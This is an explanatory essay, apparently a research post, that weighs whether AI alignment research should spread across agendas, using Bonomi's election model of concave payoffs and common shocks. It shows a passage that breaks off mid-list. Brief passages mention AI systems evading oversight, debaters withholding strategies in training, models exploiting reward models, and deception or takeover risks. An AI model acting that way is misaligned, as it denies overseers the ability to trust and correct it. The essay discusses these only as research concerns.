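# Should alignment research spread across many approaches? The argument from concave payoffs and common shocks

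## What does it mean to diversify alignment research?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers pursue several approaches at once, and they disagree about how many to pursue and how much effort each deserves. The usual reason for spreading effort is that nobody knows which approach will work. A political economy model in *Divide and Diverge* (Bonomi, 2024) suggests another reason. In the model, two rival parties with diminishing returns to power choose different platforms, because being different protects each of them against a swing that affects all voters at once. If the same logic holds for research, spreading effort is a form of insurance, worth having even when it doesn't raise the average result.

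A research agenda is a line of alignment work with its own method and assumptions about what will make AI systems safe. Diversification means dividing researchers and money among several agendas. Convergence means putting most or all of the effort into one.

People use the word "alignment" in several ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports a common definition under which an AI's goals, values and behavior should all match what its creators or operators intended. It adds that scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In practice, most research therefore deals only with behavior. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with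 human intentions, values or norms, and leaves open whether these are the developer's, the user's or a whole society's.

Two projects can both be called alignment research and have different aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals: an AI that reliably does the task a user sets, an AI that does not worsen harmful social trends, and an AI that does not pursue ends of its own against human interests. Progress on one can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object, since a more competent system could also be better at evading oversight. Projects with different aims also cannot insure each other. If work on preventing takeover fails, success in removing bias from medical software does not make up for it. A hedge needs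 agendas that aim at the same result by different routes. The agendas below all bear on the hardest version of the problem, in which systems may become more capable than the people who supervise them.

### Four agendas and what they depend on

In learning from feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as the basic technique of current alignment work, used by all the leading labs.

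In debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed the method for systems stronger than humans, in the hope that each debater would expose flaws the judge would have missed alone.

Interpretability researchers try to find out which patterns inside a model stand for which concepts and how the model gets from a question to an answer. With that knowledge, they could look for signs of deception inside the model instead of guessing from its behavior.

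*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is non-agentic, meaning it explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists or check the actions that other AI systems propose.

These agendas rest on different assumptions. Learning from feedback has the longest record: *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from simple robotics and Atari games in 2017, through text summaries in 2020, to general use in language models in 2022. But it works only where people can tell a better answer from a worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that such judgments are noisy and differ from person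 to person. A model may also learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which is why developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI systems match or exceed human ability, people may be unable to judge whether their behavior is desirable, or whether a system's own justification for it holds up.

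Debate is an answer to that difficulty, but it has its own conditions. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, name three main ones. The debaters must not hold back good strategies during training to keep those strategies from being reinforced. A dishonest debater must not be able to win with an argument whose flaw would take too much computation for either side to find. The human judges must be reliable on the smaller questions that reach them. In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by May 2025 it had not shown the same gain when the debaters had little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet build a strong safety argument on debate, though they expected better techniques to help.

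Interpretability depends less on a judge's opinion of the answer, but it requires that people can read a model's internals and learn something from them that simpler tests don't show. Some leading developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests, yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it unclear how much practical value it adds. The Scientist AI proposal depends on keeping goals from emerging in a system designed to have none. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest, among other measures, a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. The proposal also depends on somebody wanting to build such a system while the leading companies concentrate on agents.

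A single discovery could therefore undermine one of these agendas and barely affect another. For example, proof that people cannot judge the work of superhuman systems would badly set back learning from feedback. It would also set back debate, though perhaps less, and interpretability less still.

### Searching and combining

People use "diversification" for two different activities. A mountain rescue team sends parties up four valleys because it does not know where the missing climber is, and only one party needs to succeed. A climber who wears a helmet, ties on to a rope and carries a radio beacon is using several protections at once because any of them might fail.

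In alignment, searching means that some researchers study debate while others study interpretability or non-agentic systems, because nobody can tell beforehand which of these will produce a method that works. The field might eventually adopt one method and drop the rest. Combining means that a developer puts several techniques into the same system. The developer might run a model on an isolated computer, penalize actions with large side effects and have people inspect the model's internals, without relying on any one of these measures alone. Engineers call this defense in depth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a plan of this kind. The first line of defense is an attempt to build an aligned model. The second, made up of monitoring and access controls, should limit the harm if the model turns out misaligned anyway.

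Searches and combinations also have different downsides. A failed agenda in a search wastes only the effort that went into it, but techniques in a combination have to work together in one machine, and each may make that machine slower or less useful.

Still, the two activities are connected, since researchers can only combine techniques that someone has developed. The original debate proposal already said that a complete solution would probably need other methods besides debate. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments for a system's safety might add up to a decent case even if each has flaws, although critics of combination reply that most methods fail on the same hard cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further and holds that nothing can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. If that is right, a search for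 the one method that works will fail, and a broad search is valuable because it supplies parts for defense in depth.

The argument from elections applies to searching. Parties must choose their platforms before they know how public opinion will shift, much as funders and researchers must choose agendas before they know what advanced AI will look like. From here on, "diversification" means dividing effort among agendas, and "defense in depth" means using several techniques in one system.

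### An early case for a portfolio

The best early statement of the case for spreading is Krakovna's short post *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (August 2017). Long-term safety research is speculative because researchers want to make future systems safe without knowing their design, algorithms or objectives. Krakovna therefore argues that different teams should work from different assumptions. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but at least some of the teams are more likely to be right.

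Krakovna then maps the assumptions. One is how closely future AI will resemble present AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance test current systems, while those who don't are drawn to theory or alternative designs. Other assumptions concern the safety problem itself: whether to define a concept such as "side effect" directly or let a system learn it from human feedback, how abstract the solution should be, and whether a system made of many separate parts is easier to keep safe than a unified one. In 2017, Krakovna saw gaps in the research, including too little work on modular systems and less popular learning algorithms.

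On this view, a line of research is worth supporting if it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna applies this test to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for highly theoretical work. MIRI's research was controversial, but by this test it was quite useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The test is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't account for how likely each assumption is to be true. An assumption with a 2% chance of being true counts as part of the space just as one with a 50% chance does, and the post has no rule for how many people should work on either. Krakovna's reasoning is also simpler than the electoral argument. It relies only on uncertainty and the hope that a few correct teams will be enough, and doesn't depend on how much a second or third success would be worth.

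### Concave payoffs, common shocks and correlation

The electoral argument does turn on that. A payoff is concave when each further unit of success is worth less than the one before. Suppose that a hungry person values a first meal at 10 points and a second at 4. One meal for certain is worth 10. A coin toss between two meals and none offers the same number of meals on average, but it is worth only 7, half of 14. In symbols, a payoff *f* is concave if, for any two outcomes *a* and *b* and any probability *p*,

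*f*(*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) ≥ *p f*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) *f*(*b*).

The left side is the value of getting the average outcome for sure, and the right side is the average value of the gamble. Bonomi assumes the strict form, in which the left side is always greater when the outcome of the gamble is uncertain. Anyone with such a payoff gains from steadier results, even if they are no better on average.

Diminishing returns to effort are a reason to diversify that is separate from insurance, though the two are easy to confuse. Imagine ten friends looking for a ring on a beach. The first searches the most likely spot, around the towels, and the tenth mostly walks over sand the others have already checked. Each extra searcher adds less to the chance of finding the ring, but the ring is worth the same however many people look for it. In the same way, the hundredth researcher on an agenda might add little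 to its chance of success, even if success would be worth as much as ever. That is a reason to send the next researcher to a different agenda.

A common shock is an event that affects everyone at once, though not always equally or in the same direction. A hot, dry summer affects every farm in a valley, but it ruins the potatoes and sweetens the grapes. For alignment research, a common shock might be a change in how companies build AI, so that the successors to today's language models work very differently. Tools for examining the internals of current models might stop working, while theory derived from first principles could remain almost as useful as before, or become more useful.

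Correlation is the degree to which outcomes move together. If two alarm clocks each fail one morning in ten and their failures are independent, both fail on about one morning in a hundred. If they share a socket and only power cuts ever stop them, both fail one morning in ten, and the second clock adds no protection. A battery-powered second clock would add protection. Learning from feedback and debate both rely on human judgment, so they share one possible cause of failure. The potatoes and grapes are negatively correlated, meaning one tends to do well when the other does badly, which helps a farmer who grows both.

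### Who does the spreading?

A single funder can diversify alignment research by dividing a budget among agendas and comparing what the next dollar would do in each. Companies, universities and individual researchers choose for themselves, and they have careers and reputations to consider as well as the state of the field. They may all choose the same agenda because it looks best to each of them, as ten farmers with one field each might all plant wheat.

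Krakovna's advice was partly for funders. The post credits a grant program of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with making the field more varied by drawing in researchers from different backgrounds, and suggests that grantmakers might filter proposals for quality and then choose among them by lottery. Bonomi's parties have no such coordinator. Each picks the platform that serves it best, and their platforms differ because they compete. So the electoral result predicts what independent actors will do, whereas the claim about alignment is usually advice on what the field ought to do, and either could be true without the other. The field also has no agreed plan to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that its contributors largely agreed on which problems need work but did not all agree on how to rank them.

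Carried over from parties to research agendas, the argument has three steps:

1. The payoff from alignment research is concave. The first gains in safety are worth more than later ones, so moderate success for certain is better than a gamble between triumph and failure with the same average.
2. Shocks are common. One development, such as a new way of building AI, can change the prospects of every agenda at once, and it can help some while it harms others.
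3. Therefore the field should spread its researchers and money over agendas that such a shock would affect differently, so that an event that ruins one of them leaves others standing.

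## What does the electoral result prove?

The three-step argument takes its logic from a theorem about elections, which holds only under certain assumptions. The August 2026 version of Bonomi's *Divide and Diverge* examines why politicians sharpen divisions among voters when broad appeal ought to win elections. It shows that two parties choose different platforms even when they are as alike as possible, with no ideology, loyal following or head start, and want only political power. Standard models of two-party competition predict instead that parties who care only about office will both move to the center, since a party further out loses votes to its rival.

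### Voters, shocks and power

Two parties, A and B, announce their platforms at the same time. A platform is a position on one or more issues, such as the level of taxation. Voters belong to groups, each with an ideal policy. A group likes a platform less the further the platform is from that ideal.

Between the announcement and the vote, an event such as a recession or a scandal changes every voter's opinion of the parties by the same amount. Bonomi represents this common shock as a single number, which is equally likely to be positive, favoring B, or negative, favoring A. The members of a group vote for A if they prefer A's platform by at least as much as the shock favors B. A group that strongly prefers A's platform therefore still votes for A after a shock that moderately favors B, while a group that sees no difference between the platforms votes for whichever party the shock favors.

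In the model, votes determine power, which includes seats, committee posts, appointments and influence through allied organizations. Total power is constant, so one party gains exactly what the other loses. More votes always bring more power, but not necessarily in proportion. For example, a party can get a bonus for winning a majority.

The result depends on the assumption that the value of power to a party is strictly concave, meaning that each additional unit of power is worth less than the last. Bonomi treats a party as an organization whose members differ in how much they can do for it, whether by governing well, raising money or mobilizing voters. A party with only a little power gives its few positions to its most valuable members. With more power, it can also place members who contribute less. This makes the value of power concave even if nobody in the party dislikes risk. Bonomi's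 April 2026 draft adds two other possible reasons for concavity. Party insiders share the benefits of office, and each of them values an extra dollar less the more they already have. The cost of coordinating and disciplining a coalition may also grow faster than its power.

Suppose that the value of power is the square root of a party's share of it. The first half of all power is then worth 0.707 and the second half only 0.293. If power shifts from a total victory for one party to an even split, the weak party gains 0.707 and the strong one loses 0.293. The amount of power hasn't changed, but the two parties together get more out of it. In general, writing *v*(*s*) for the value to a party of winning a share *s* of the votes, the assumptions imply that

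*v*(*s*) + *v*(1 − *s*) > *v*(1) + *v*(0) for every *s* between 0 and 1.

The left side is the combined value when the parties divide the votes, and the right side is the combined value when one party wins them all. This inequality is enough for the parties to choose different platforms.

### Why neither party copies the other

Proposition 1 concerns equilibria, meaning pairs of platforms at which neither party can do better by changing its own platform alone. It states that in any such equilibrium, the platforms differ. (The proposition covers equilibria in which each party picks one definite platform instead of choosing at random.)

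When both parties offer the same platform, no group has a policy reason to prefer either one, so the shock decides every vote. If the shock favors one party even slightly, every group votes for that party, which gets all the power. Each party therefore has an even chance of getting all the power or none.

If A now moves its platform a little to the right, groups on the right prefer the new platform and stay with A even when the news is mildly against it. Groups on the left prefer B's platform and leave A even when the news is mildly in its favor. A therefore has only some of the power in mildly good times, instead of all of it, but keeps some in mildly bad times, instead of none. Bonomi compares this to turning a cliff into a staircase, because A's power now falls in steps as the news gets worse.

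If the shared platform was the one that would win the most power on average, a very small move loses A about as much power in good times as it saves in bad times. A still benefits, even though it wins no more power on average, because the power it saves goes to its most valuable members, while the power it gives up would have gone to its least valuable ones. From other shared platforms the amounts may not balance, but A still benefits from moving in at least one direction. If both parties stood far to the right, for instance, A could gain by moving left.

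The proof examines how A's payoff changes as A moves its platform past B's. If a platform is A's best choice, the payoff can't be falling just before that point or rising just after it. But when A passes B, the order in which the groups would desert A reverses, which makes the slope of the payoff jump upward. The graph has a kink there, like the bottom of a V that may be tilted to one side, so the point can't be a peak. This is true whatever platform B chooses, so copying B is never A's best reply.

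### How far apart the parties stand

Proposition 1 leaves open whether an equilibrium exists and how different the platforms are. Proposition 2 settles both questions for a more specific case, in which there is one policy issue, voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between a platform and their ideal, and the shock is equally likely to take any value between −φ and φ. That range must be wide enough that neither party can be certain of winning any group.

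An equilibrium then exists, and it always involves the same two platforms, a left one *L* and a right one *R*. Nothing in the model determines which party takes which. Each platform is a weighted average of the groups' ideal policies, with these weights:

- In *L*, a group's weight is the value the left party gains by adding that group when it already has every group further left.
- In *R*, a group's weight is the value the right party gains by adding that group when it already has every group further right.

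Because the first supporters are the most valuable, the left party gives extra weight to the left half of the electorate and the right party to the right half. A large group gets more weight than a small one in the same position. If *v* is scaled so that *v*(1) − *v*(0) = 1, the weights in each platform add up to one.

Both parties then expect the same payoff:

payoff = (*v*(1) + *v*(0)) / 2 + (*R* − *L*)² / (2φ).

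With identical platforms, a party would get the average of *v*(1) and *v*(0) from the coin toss. The rest of its payoff is the insurance gain, which is the squared distance between the platforms divided by 2φ.

The position of φ in this formula means that a wider range of shocks makes the insurance gain smaller, though one might expect insurance to be worth more in a riskier world. Different platforms only help when the shock is small enough for one side of the electorate to ignore it. A huge scandal drives away every group, however well the platform suits them, so a party seldom benefits from this protection if most shocks are huge.

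### A worked example

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with its ideal policy at −1 and the other at 1. Power is proportional to votes, its value is the square root of the vote share, and the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5.

The left party gains √0.5 = 0.707 from winning its first group and 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 from adding the other. Its platform is therefore

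0.707 × (−1) + 0.293 × 1 = −0.414,

and the right party's is 0.414. The distance between them is 0.828. Its square is 0.686, and dividing that by 2 × 5 gives an insurance gain of about 0.069. Each party's payoff rises from 0.5 to about 0.569.

The same figure comes from counting the possible outcomes. The voters at 1 are 0.586 away from the right party's platform and 1.414 away from the left party's. They prefer the right party by the difference between the squared distances, which is 2 − 0.343 = 1.657. They vote for it unless a shock larger than that favors the left party, which happens about a third of the time. The same is true of the voters at −1, with the parties reversed.

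| | Both platforms at 0 | Platforms at −0.414 and 0.414 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning all the votes | 50% | 33.4% |
| Chance of winning half | 0% | 33.1% |
| Chance of winning none | 50% | 33.4% |
| Expected vote share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.569 |

The expected vote share is one half in both cases, so the whole gain comes from steadier results. A party will even accept a lower expected vote share to get them. If both parties start at 0 and one moves to 0.1, its expected vote share falls from 0.5 to 0.499, but its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.507 because it now has a 4% chance of ending up with half the votes.

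A party will sacrifice only so many votes. Against a rival at −0.414, the right party could move all the way to 1, the position its own supporters like best. It would then win nothing only 30% of the time, but it would also win everything only 13% of the time. Its expected vote share would drop to 0.417 and its payoff to 0.534.

The parties also get less insurance than they would like. If they could both commit to the extremes, at −1 and 1, each would expect 0.666. But neither would stay there, because with its rival at −1, the right party could move back to 0.414 and expect 0.700. Competition pushes the parties apart when they are too similar, but it still leaves them closer together than would suit them both best.

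### What widens the gap

The more sharply the value of additional power falls, the further apart the parties stand. In the example, if the value of power were the fourth root of the vote share instead of the square root, the first half of the vote would be worth 0.841 and the platforms would move out to −0.682 and 0.682. Bonomi proves a general version of this. If a few members, such as leaders or donors, produce most of a party's value, keeping enough power for them matters more, and the platforms move further apart or stay the same distance apart.

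Disagreement among voters has a similar effect. When the two halves of the electorate move apart, the platforms follow and both parties gain. A party can even benefit when its opponent's supporters become more hostile to it. Suppose that the left group in the example moves from −1 to −1.1. It then votes for the right party 31.7% of the time instead of 33.4%. But the left party follows its supporters and becomes less attractive to the group at 1, which then votes for the right party more often. The right party's payoff rises from 0.569 to 0.576.

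With several issues, the parties must also choose what to disagree about. Bonomi shows that for electorates with a regular, symmetric shape, the parties do best by separating along the combination of issues on which voters differ most. Two electorates can be just as divided as each other on taxes and on immigration, yet offer different amounts of insurance, because a party can hold the same supporters on both issues if the same people oppose each other on both, but not if the divisions cut across each other.

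Bonomi compares this prediction with the 2024 American National Election Study, a large survey of US voters. Across seven issues, the main line of disagreement among 1,954 respondents lay only 3 degrees from the line between the positions they attributed to Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. But voters' views of the candidates may reflect partisan loyalty, and Bonomi calls the exercise descriptive. The match is also weak evidence of motive, since parties might divide along that line for reasons other than insurance. Two earlier findings are more directly relevant to insurance. Voters punish a sitting president less for a weak economy when politics is more polarized, and the quality of candidates for the US House matters less when they are ideologically far apart. Both findings fit the idea that distance protects parties from bad news, but neither shows that parties choose their platforms for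 that reason.

### When the parties converge

If every unit of power is worth the same to a party, the insurance gain disappears. In the example, each group then has a weight of one half in both platforms, and both parties choose the center, 0. Moving away would still make a party's results steadier, but the party would no longer value that. The gain shrinks gradually as value becomes closer to linear. If value is the vote share raised to the power 0.9, which is nearly linear, the platforms are only 0.07 from the center and the insurance gain is about 0.002. If later units of power are worth more than earlier ones, parties prefer the gamble. Bonomi shows that any shared platform that is an equilibrium under linear value is still an equilibrium in that case.

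The parties also converge when all voters want the same policy, because a party that moves away from it gains no loyal group.

Voter-specific noise can have the same effect. In the basic model, all voters react to the same shock, but real voters also have personal reasons to like one party, such as a family tradition or a chance meeting with a candidate. Bonomi proves in the April draft that a small amount of such noise does not change the equilibrium platforms. In the August version, Bonomi reports that as the noise grows, the gap between the platforms at first stays the same, then shrinks and finally vanishes. With a lot of noise, a party whose platform is identical to its rival's loses only some of its voters after a mildly bad shock, instead of all of them, so it already has much of the protection that a different platform would provide. The case for being different is therefore strongest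 when a common shock affects everyone.

A large prize for winning a majority weakens the result too. Suppose that 40% of voters want −1, 20% want 0 and 40% want 1, with the square-root value as before. If power is proportional to votes, the platforms are at −0.407 and 0.407. If the majority winner gets 80% of the power and the parties split the rest in proportion to votes, the platforms move in to −0.242 and 0.242. As the prize approaches 100% of the power, both parties converge on the voters in the middle, because keeping a loyal minority brings a party almost no power.

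Convergence also appears in an earlier model with a similar mechanism. *The Race to the Base* (Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir, 2018) studies legislative elections in which one party may start out more popular. Winning a majority brings a large reward, but the losing party also values the seats it wins. When the parties are about equally popular, both have a real chance of a majority, so both aim for the median voter in the median district. When one party is moderately ahead, it keeps the center while the weaker party retreats to its core supporters to save what seats it can. When the lead is very large, the stronger party moves past the center to compete for the weaker party's moderate voters. The platforms are therefore furthest apart when the lead is moderate.

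Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with the 2017 British election, which the Conservatives began with a 20-point lead in the polls. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, made 42% of his campaign visits to seats that Labour had previously won by more than 20 points. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, made 61% of hers to seats that Labour held.

The two models disagree about evenly matched parties mainly because they treat voters' loyalties differently. In *The Race to the Base*, voters have attachments to the parties that don't depend on platforms. Even when the platforms are the same, some voters leave a party later than others, so each party has a protected base. That base lets it compete for the center if the prize for a majority is large enough. Bonomi's parties have no such base and can get one only by offering different platforms. The result therefore supports differing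 from a rival only when a party with a concave payoff has no other protection and differing actually provides it.

### The cost to voters

Choosing different platforms can insure the parties against swings in their power but make policy less predictable for voters. Bonomi assumes that a country's policy is the average of the two platforms, weighted by each party's share of power. In the two-group example, identical platforms at 0 would always produce a policy of 0. With different platforms, the policy is −0.414, 0 or 0.414, each a third of the time.

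Voters' dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal policy, so these swings hurt them on balance. At a constant policy of 0, each voter's loss is 1. When the platforms differ, the average loss is about 1.115. In general, the welfare loss compared with the best fixed policy is the squared distance between the average policy and the best one, plus the variance of the policy, and parties consider neither when choosing their platforms.

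A bigger prize for the majority could reduce this volatility by bringing the platforms closer together. Voters would clearly gain if the middle voter's ideal policy were also the best one for the electorate as a whole. But if it is far from the average of all voters' ideals, the country may replace an unpredictable policy with one that is consistently poor.

The finding that differentiation harms voters depends on the assumption that everyone knows in advance what voters want. Bonomi notes that when voters' preferences are uncertain, different platforms can improve welfare. The electorate can then pick the policy that suits it better on election day, whereas it would have no choice if both parties had already settled on the same one.

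## Does the electoral result carry over to research?

Bonomi writes about elections and does not apply the model to research. The theorems apply to alignment research only if each part of an election has a counterpart in research that behaves the same way. There are two ways to match the parts. Research groups may compete for support as parties compete for votes, or a single funder may divide a budget among several lines of research.

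| In the election | Groups competing for support | A funder choosing agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | Research groups | Lines of research in one budget |
| Platform | The agenda a group adopts | The agenda each line follows |
| Voter groups with different ideals | Donors, employers and recruits with different convictions | Possible states of the world, such as different kinds of future AI |
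| Common popularity shock | News that changes everyone's opinion of the groups | News about which methods work |
| Power | Funding, staff and influence | Success in making AI safe |
| Concave value of power | The first grants keep a group's best people | The first gains in safety are worth more than later ones |

Competing groups resemble parties fairly closely, because their supporters have convictions and choose whom to back. A funder's lines of research have no interests of their own, so only the funder's payoff counts. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes a choice like the funder's. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, found that the value of adding a mentor depends on which mentors it has already picked, so it aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets". Bonomi's parties are in a similar position, since the value of winning a voter group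 depends on which groups a party already has.

### Success is shared, but funding is not

In the model, whatever one party wins, the other loses. Funding works much like this when the total is fixed, because a grant to a debate team is money that an interpretability team doesn't get. But both teams benefit if either finds a way to make AI systems safe, and developers can use the method whichever team found it.

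Parties cannot increase the total amount of power by choosing different platforms, so they gain only because their concave payoffs make steadier power worth more to them. A funder could have a reason to spread even without a concave payoff, because different agendas can increase the total amount of success, since one may work where another fails.

A method that works helps everyone only if they want the same thing from it. Jha and colleagues describe a recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers want, but that critics call misaligned with social values such as cohesion or truthfulness. A technique that made systems follow their designers' wishes more closely would not help those critics.

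Competition for a fixed prize can also waste knowledge. In *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games*, Kartik, Squintani and Tinn (2025) study elections between two candidates who care only about winning and each have private information about what policies would do. Under certain statistical conditions, voters do no better than they would with efficient use of just one candidate's information. Research groups that cared only about their share of a fixed budget might waste what they know in a similar way. Researchers who also want AI to be safe are not in a constant-sum contest, so the result doesn't apply directly to them.

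### Some shocks sink every agenda

Somebody wins an election however bad a scandal is, but every alignment agenda could fail. New evidence may show that interpretability works better than debate, or that neither works. Spreading effort across agendas protects a funder against changes in their relative prospects, but not against the discovery that the whole problem is harder than anyone thought.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) takes this possibility seriously and describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, safety is achievable but takes substantial scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

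In that last case, no division of effort among alignment agendas would help. Anthropic's plan for that case is to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and to warn the world, so that others do not develop dangerous systems. This is still a hedge, but it puts effort into warning people instead of into another attempt at alignment.

Agendas can also share a weakness without being hopeless. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques that always fail together protect no better than one. Likewise, ten research agendas that always fail together are no more likely than one to find a solution.

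### States of the world take the place of voters

Parties gain from being different only if voters disagree. For a funder, disagreeing voters correspond to possible states of the world that favor different agendas. Krakovna mapped assumptions in 2017 that describe such states, but did not assign them probabilities.

In Anthropic's intermediate scenario, for example, the best agenda depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is moderately easy, the company expects to make a lot of progress by refining methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers in line with written principles. If it is moderately hard, interpretability looks most promising. A funder who doesn't know which is true has a reason to support both. But if one agenda were best in every case, uncertainty about which case holds would not be a reason to fund another, though diminishing returns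 to effort might be.

Bonomi makes a similar distinction in analyzing public information. When voters have a common interest and learn which policy serves it, both parties move to that policy, so voters gain and the parties' payoffs stay the same. When voters learn which of them a policy would help and which it would hurt, the platforms move apart and both parties gain. In research, proof that one method works on every kind of AI system would be a reason to converge on it, while evidence that it works on language models but fails on other designs would be a reason to keep other agendas going.

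The comparison between voters and states has a serious flaw, however. All the voter groups exist at once, so under proportional rules a party that wins 40% of the votes is guaranteed 40% of the power. But only one state of the world comes true, so an agenda that works in states with a total probability of 40% will either succeed or fail. If value is the square root of success, a guaranteed 40% success has a value of 0.632, while a 40% chance of complete success has an expected value of only 0.4.

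A funder therefore cannot use Bonomi's formula for the platforms to decide how much weight to give each state. The formula measures the value of the support a party adds group by group, whereas a funder has to estimate how much safety each state would bring and then average over the states. A concave payoff matters to a funder only if partial success is possible.

### Insurance for the parties

Even if every part of the electoral model had an exact counterpart in research, the result would not support a recommendation to diversify. The model shows that being different protects the parties, but in its basic form this harms voters by making policy less predictable. In a literal research version, groups would spread out to protect themselves and leave the public worse off, which gives the public little reason to fund them.

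The model also predicts where rivals end up, which may not be where anyone wants them. In the two-group example, competition leaves the parties further apart than voters would like but closer together than the parties would like. So even if research groups do spread out as the model predicts, a funder can't infer from that how much spreading is best.

### A prediction about research groups

The model transfers fairly directly as an account of how groups protect their funding and standing. Imagine two equally well-known groups that both work on debate in the same way. Donors would choose between them mainly on reputation, so one embarrassing retraction could send all the money to the rival. If one group moves to interpretability, donors who believe in interpretability will probably stay with it through a moderate embarrassment. The group gives up some donors who prefer debate, but it is less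 likely to lose everything. That matters a lot if its first grants pay for its most essential people.

The prediction is strongest for groups that are evenly matched and have no loyal backers, but many real groups are unevenly matched and do have loyal backers. In *The Race to the Base*, Bernhardt and colleagues found that nearly equal parties with loyal voters both aim for the center when winning a majority matters enough. Research groups with secure donors might likewise all pursue the most popular agenda if it brought a large enough prize.

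Evidence from science funding is mixed. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review, reports studies in which competition for grants disadvantages high-risk research, possibly because reviewers are conservative. It also reports that papers funded through competition appear more novel than those funded by block grants, which institutions receive without competing for each project. A simulation combined with historical data suggests that communities working on complex problems may hold on to popular but incorrect ideas. None of this work measures how far apart rival groups stand, so it tests the prediction only indirectly.

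The model does suggest that competition should produce more variety when there are several funders with different convictions than when there is one. Bonomi's voters disagree, and each group backs the platform it prefers. A single panel that judges every proposal by the same standard is more like an electorate in which everyone agrees, and in that case the parties converge.

No published work appears to apply Bonomi's model to research or to criticize doing so. The nearest argument, in Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, concerns political advocacy. Leicht worries that policymakers may treat all AI safety advocates as one group and reject them together, for instance because they associate safety with left-wing opposition to AI progress. Leicht recommends a more varied movement, so that a political swing against some advocates does not hit nearly all of them. As in Bonomi's model, difference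 protects against a common shock. But Leicht's advice is for people who share a goal, unlike Bonomi's rival parties, and it concerns policies and public image rather than technical agendas.

### A better argument for a funder

A funder needs an argument that starts from the public's interest, and an older model of elections provides one. In *The Case for Responsible Parties*, Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani (2009) study a common shock that changes what voters want, whereas the shock in Bonomi's model changes how much they like a party. For example, a weakening economy may make every voter favor public spending more after the parties have announced their platforms. A shock of this kind is closer to news about alignment, which can change which method the world needs.

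In the simplest example, the shock moves every voter's ideal policy one unit left or right with equal probability. If both parties stand at 0, a voter whose ideal starts at 0.5 ends up either 0.5 or 1.5 away from the winning policy, an average of 1. If the parties stand at −1 and 1, the party that suits the new median voter wins, and this voter is 0.5 away in either case. Voters with other starting points also do better, though those far from the center gain only because they dislike risk.

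The paper proves more generally that when the parties don't know what the median voter will want, every voter benefits from some distance between the platforms, up to a limit. Each platform is a less accurate guess than the center would be, but the better of the two is more accurate. The best distance grows with the uncertainty, whereas in Bonomi's model a wider range of shocks makes the insurance gain smaller. If the parties already know what the median voter wants, moving both platforms away from it always hurts a majority.

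Parties that care only about office don't offer voters this choice. Both stand at the expected center, because the benefit of a choice goes to the voters. This is the reverse of Bonomi's result, in which parties stand further apart than voters would like. A funder who cares about the outcome can pay for variety that competition would not supply.

In a research version, future AI systems fall on a scale from −1 (they work nothing like today's language models) to 1 (they work very much like them). Each agenda suits one point on the scale, and its loss of safety is the square of the distance between that point and the truth. Every point is equally likely to be the truth, and developers can adopt whichever agenda's method turns out to fit better.

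| Agendas funded | Average loss |
|---|---|
| One, at 0 | 0.333 |
| Two, at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Two, at −1 and 1 | 0.333 |

Two moderately different agendas remove three-quarters of the loss, but two extreme ones do no better than a single agenda in the middle, so more variety is not always better. The gain comes from being able to choose between agendas after the news arrives, and it does not require a concave payoff. If the loss were the distance instead of its square, the agendas at −0.5 and 0.5 would still halve it, from 0.5 to 0.25.

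The repaired argument, then, is that a funder who doesn't know what kind of AI people will need to make safe should support agendas suited to different possibilities, so that a method that fits is available when the answer becomes clearer. It depends on four conditions:

- **A suitable payoff.** The result must depend mainly on how well the best available method fits, or the first gains in safety must be worth more than later ones. If most of the value comes from pushing one agenda as far as it will go, concentrating may be better.
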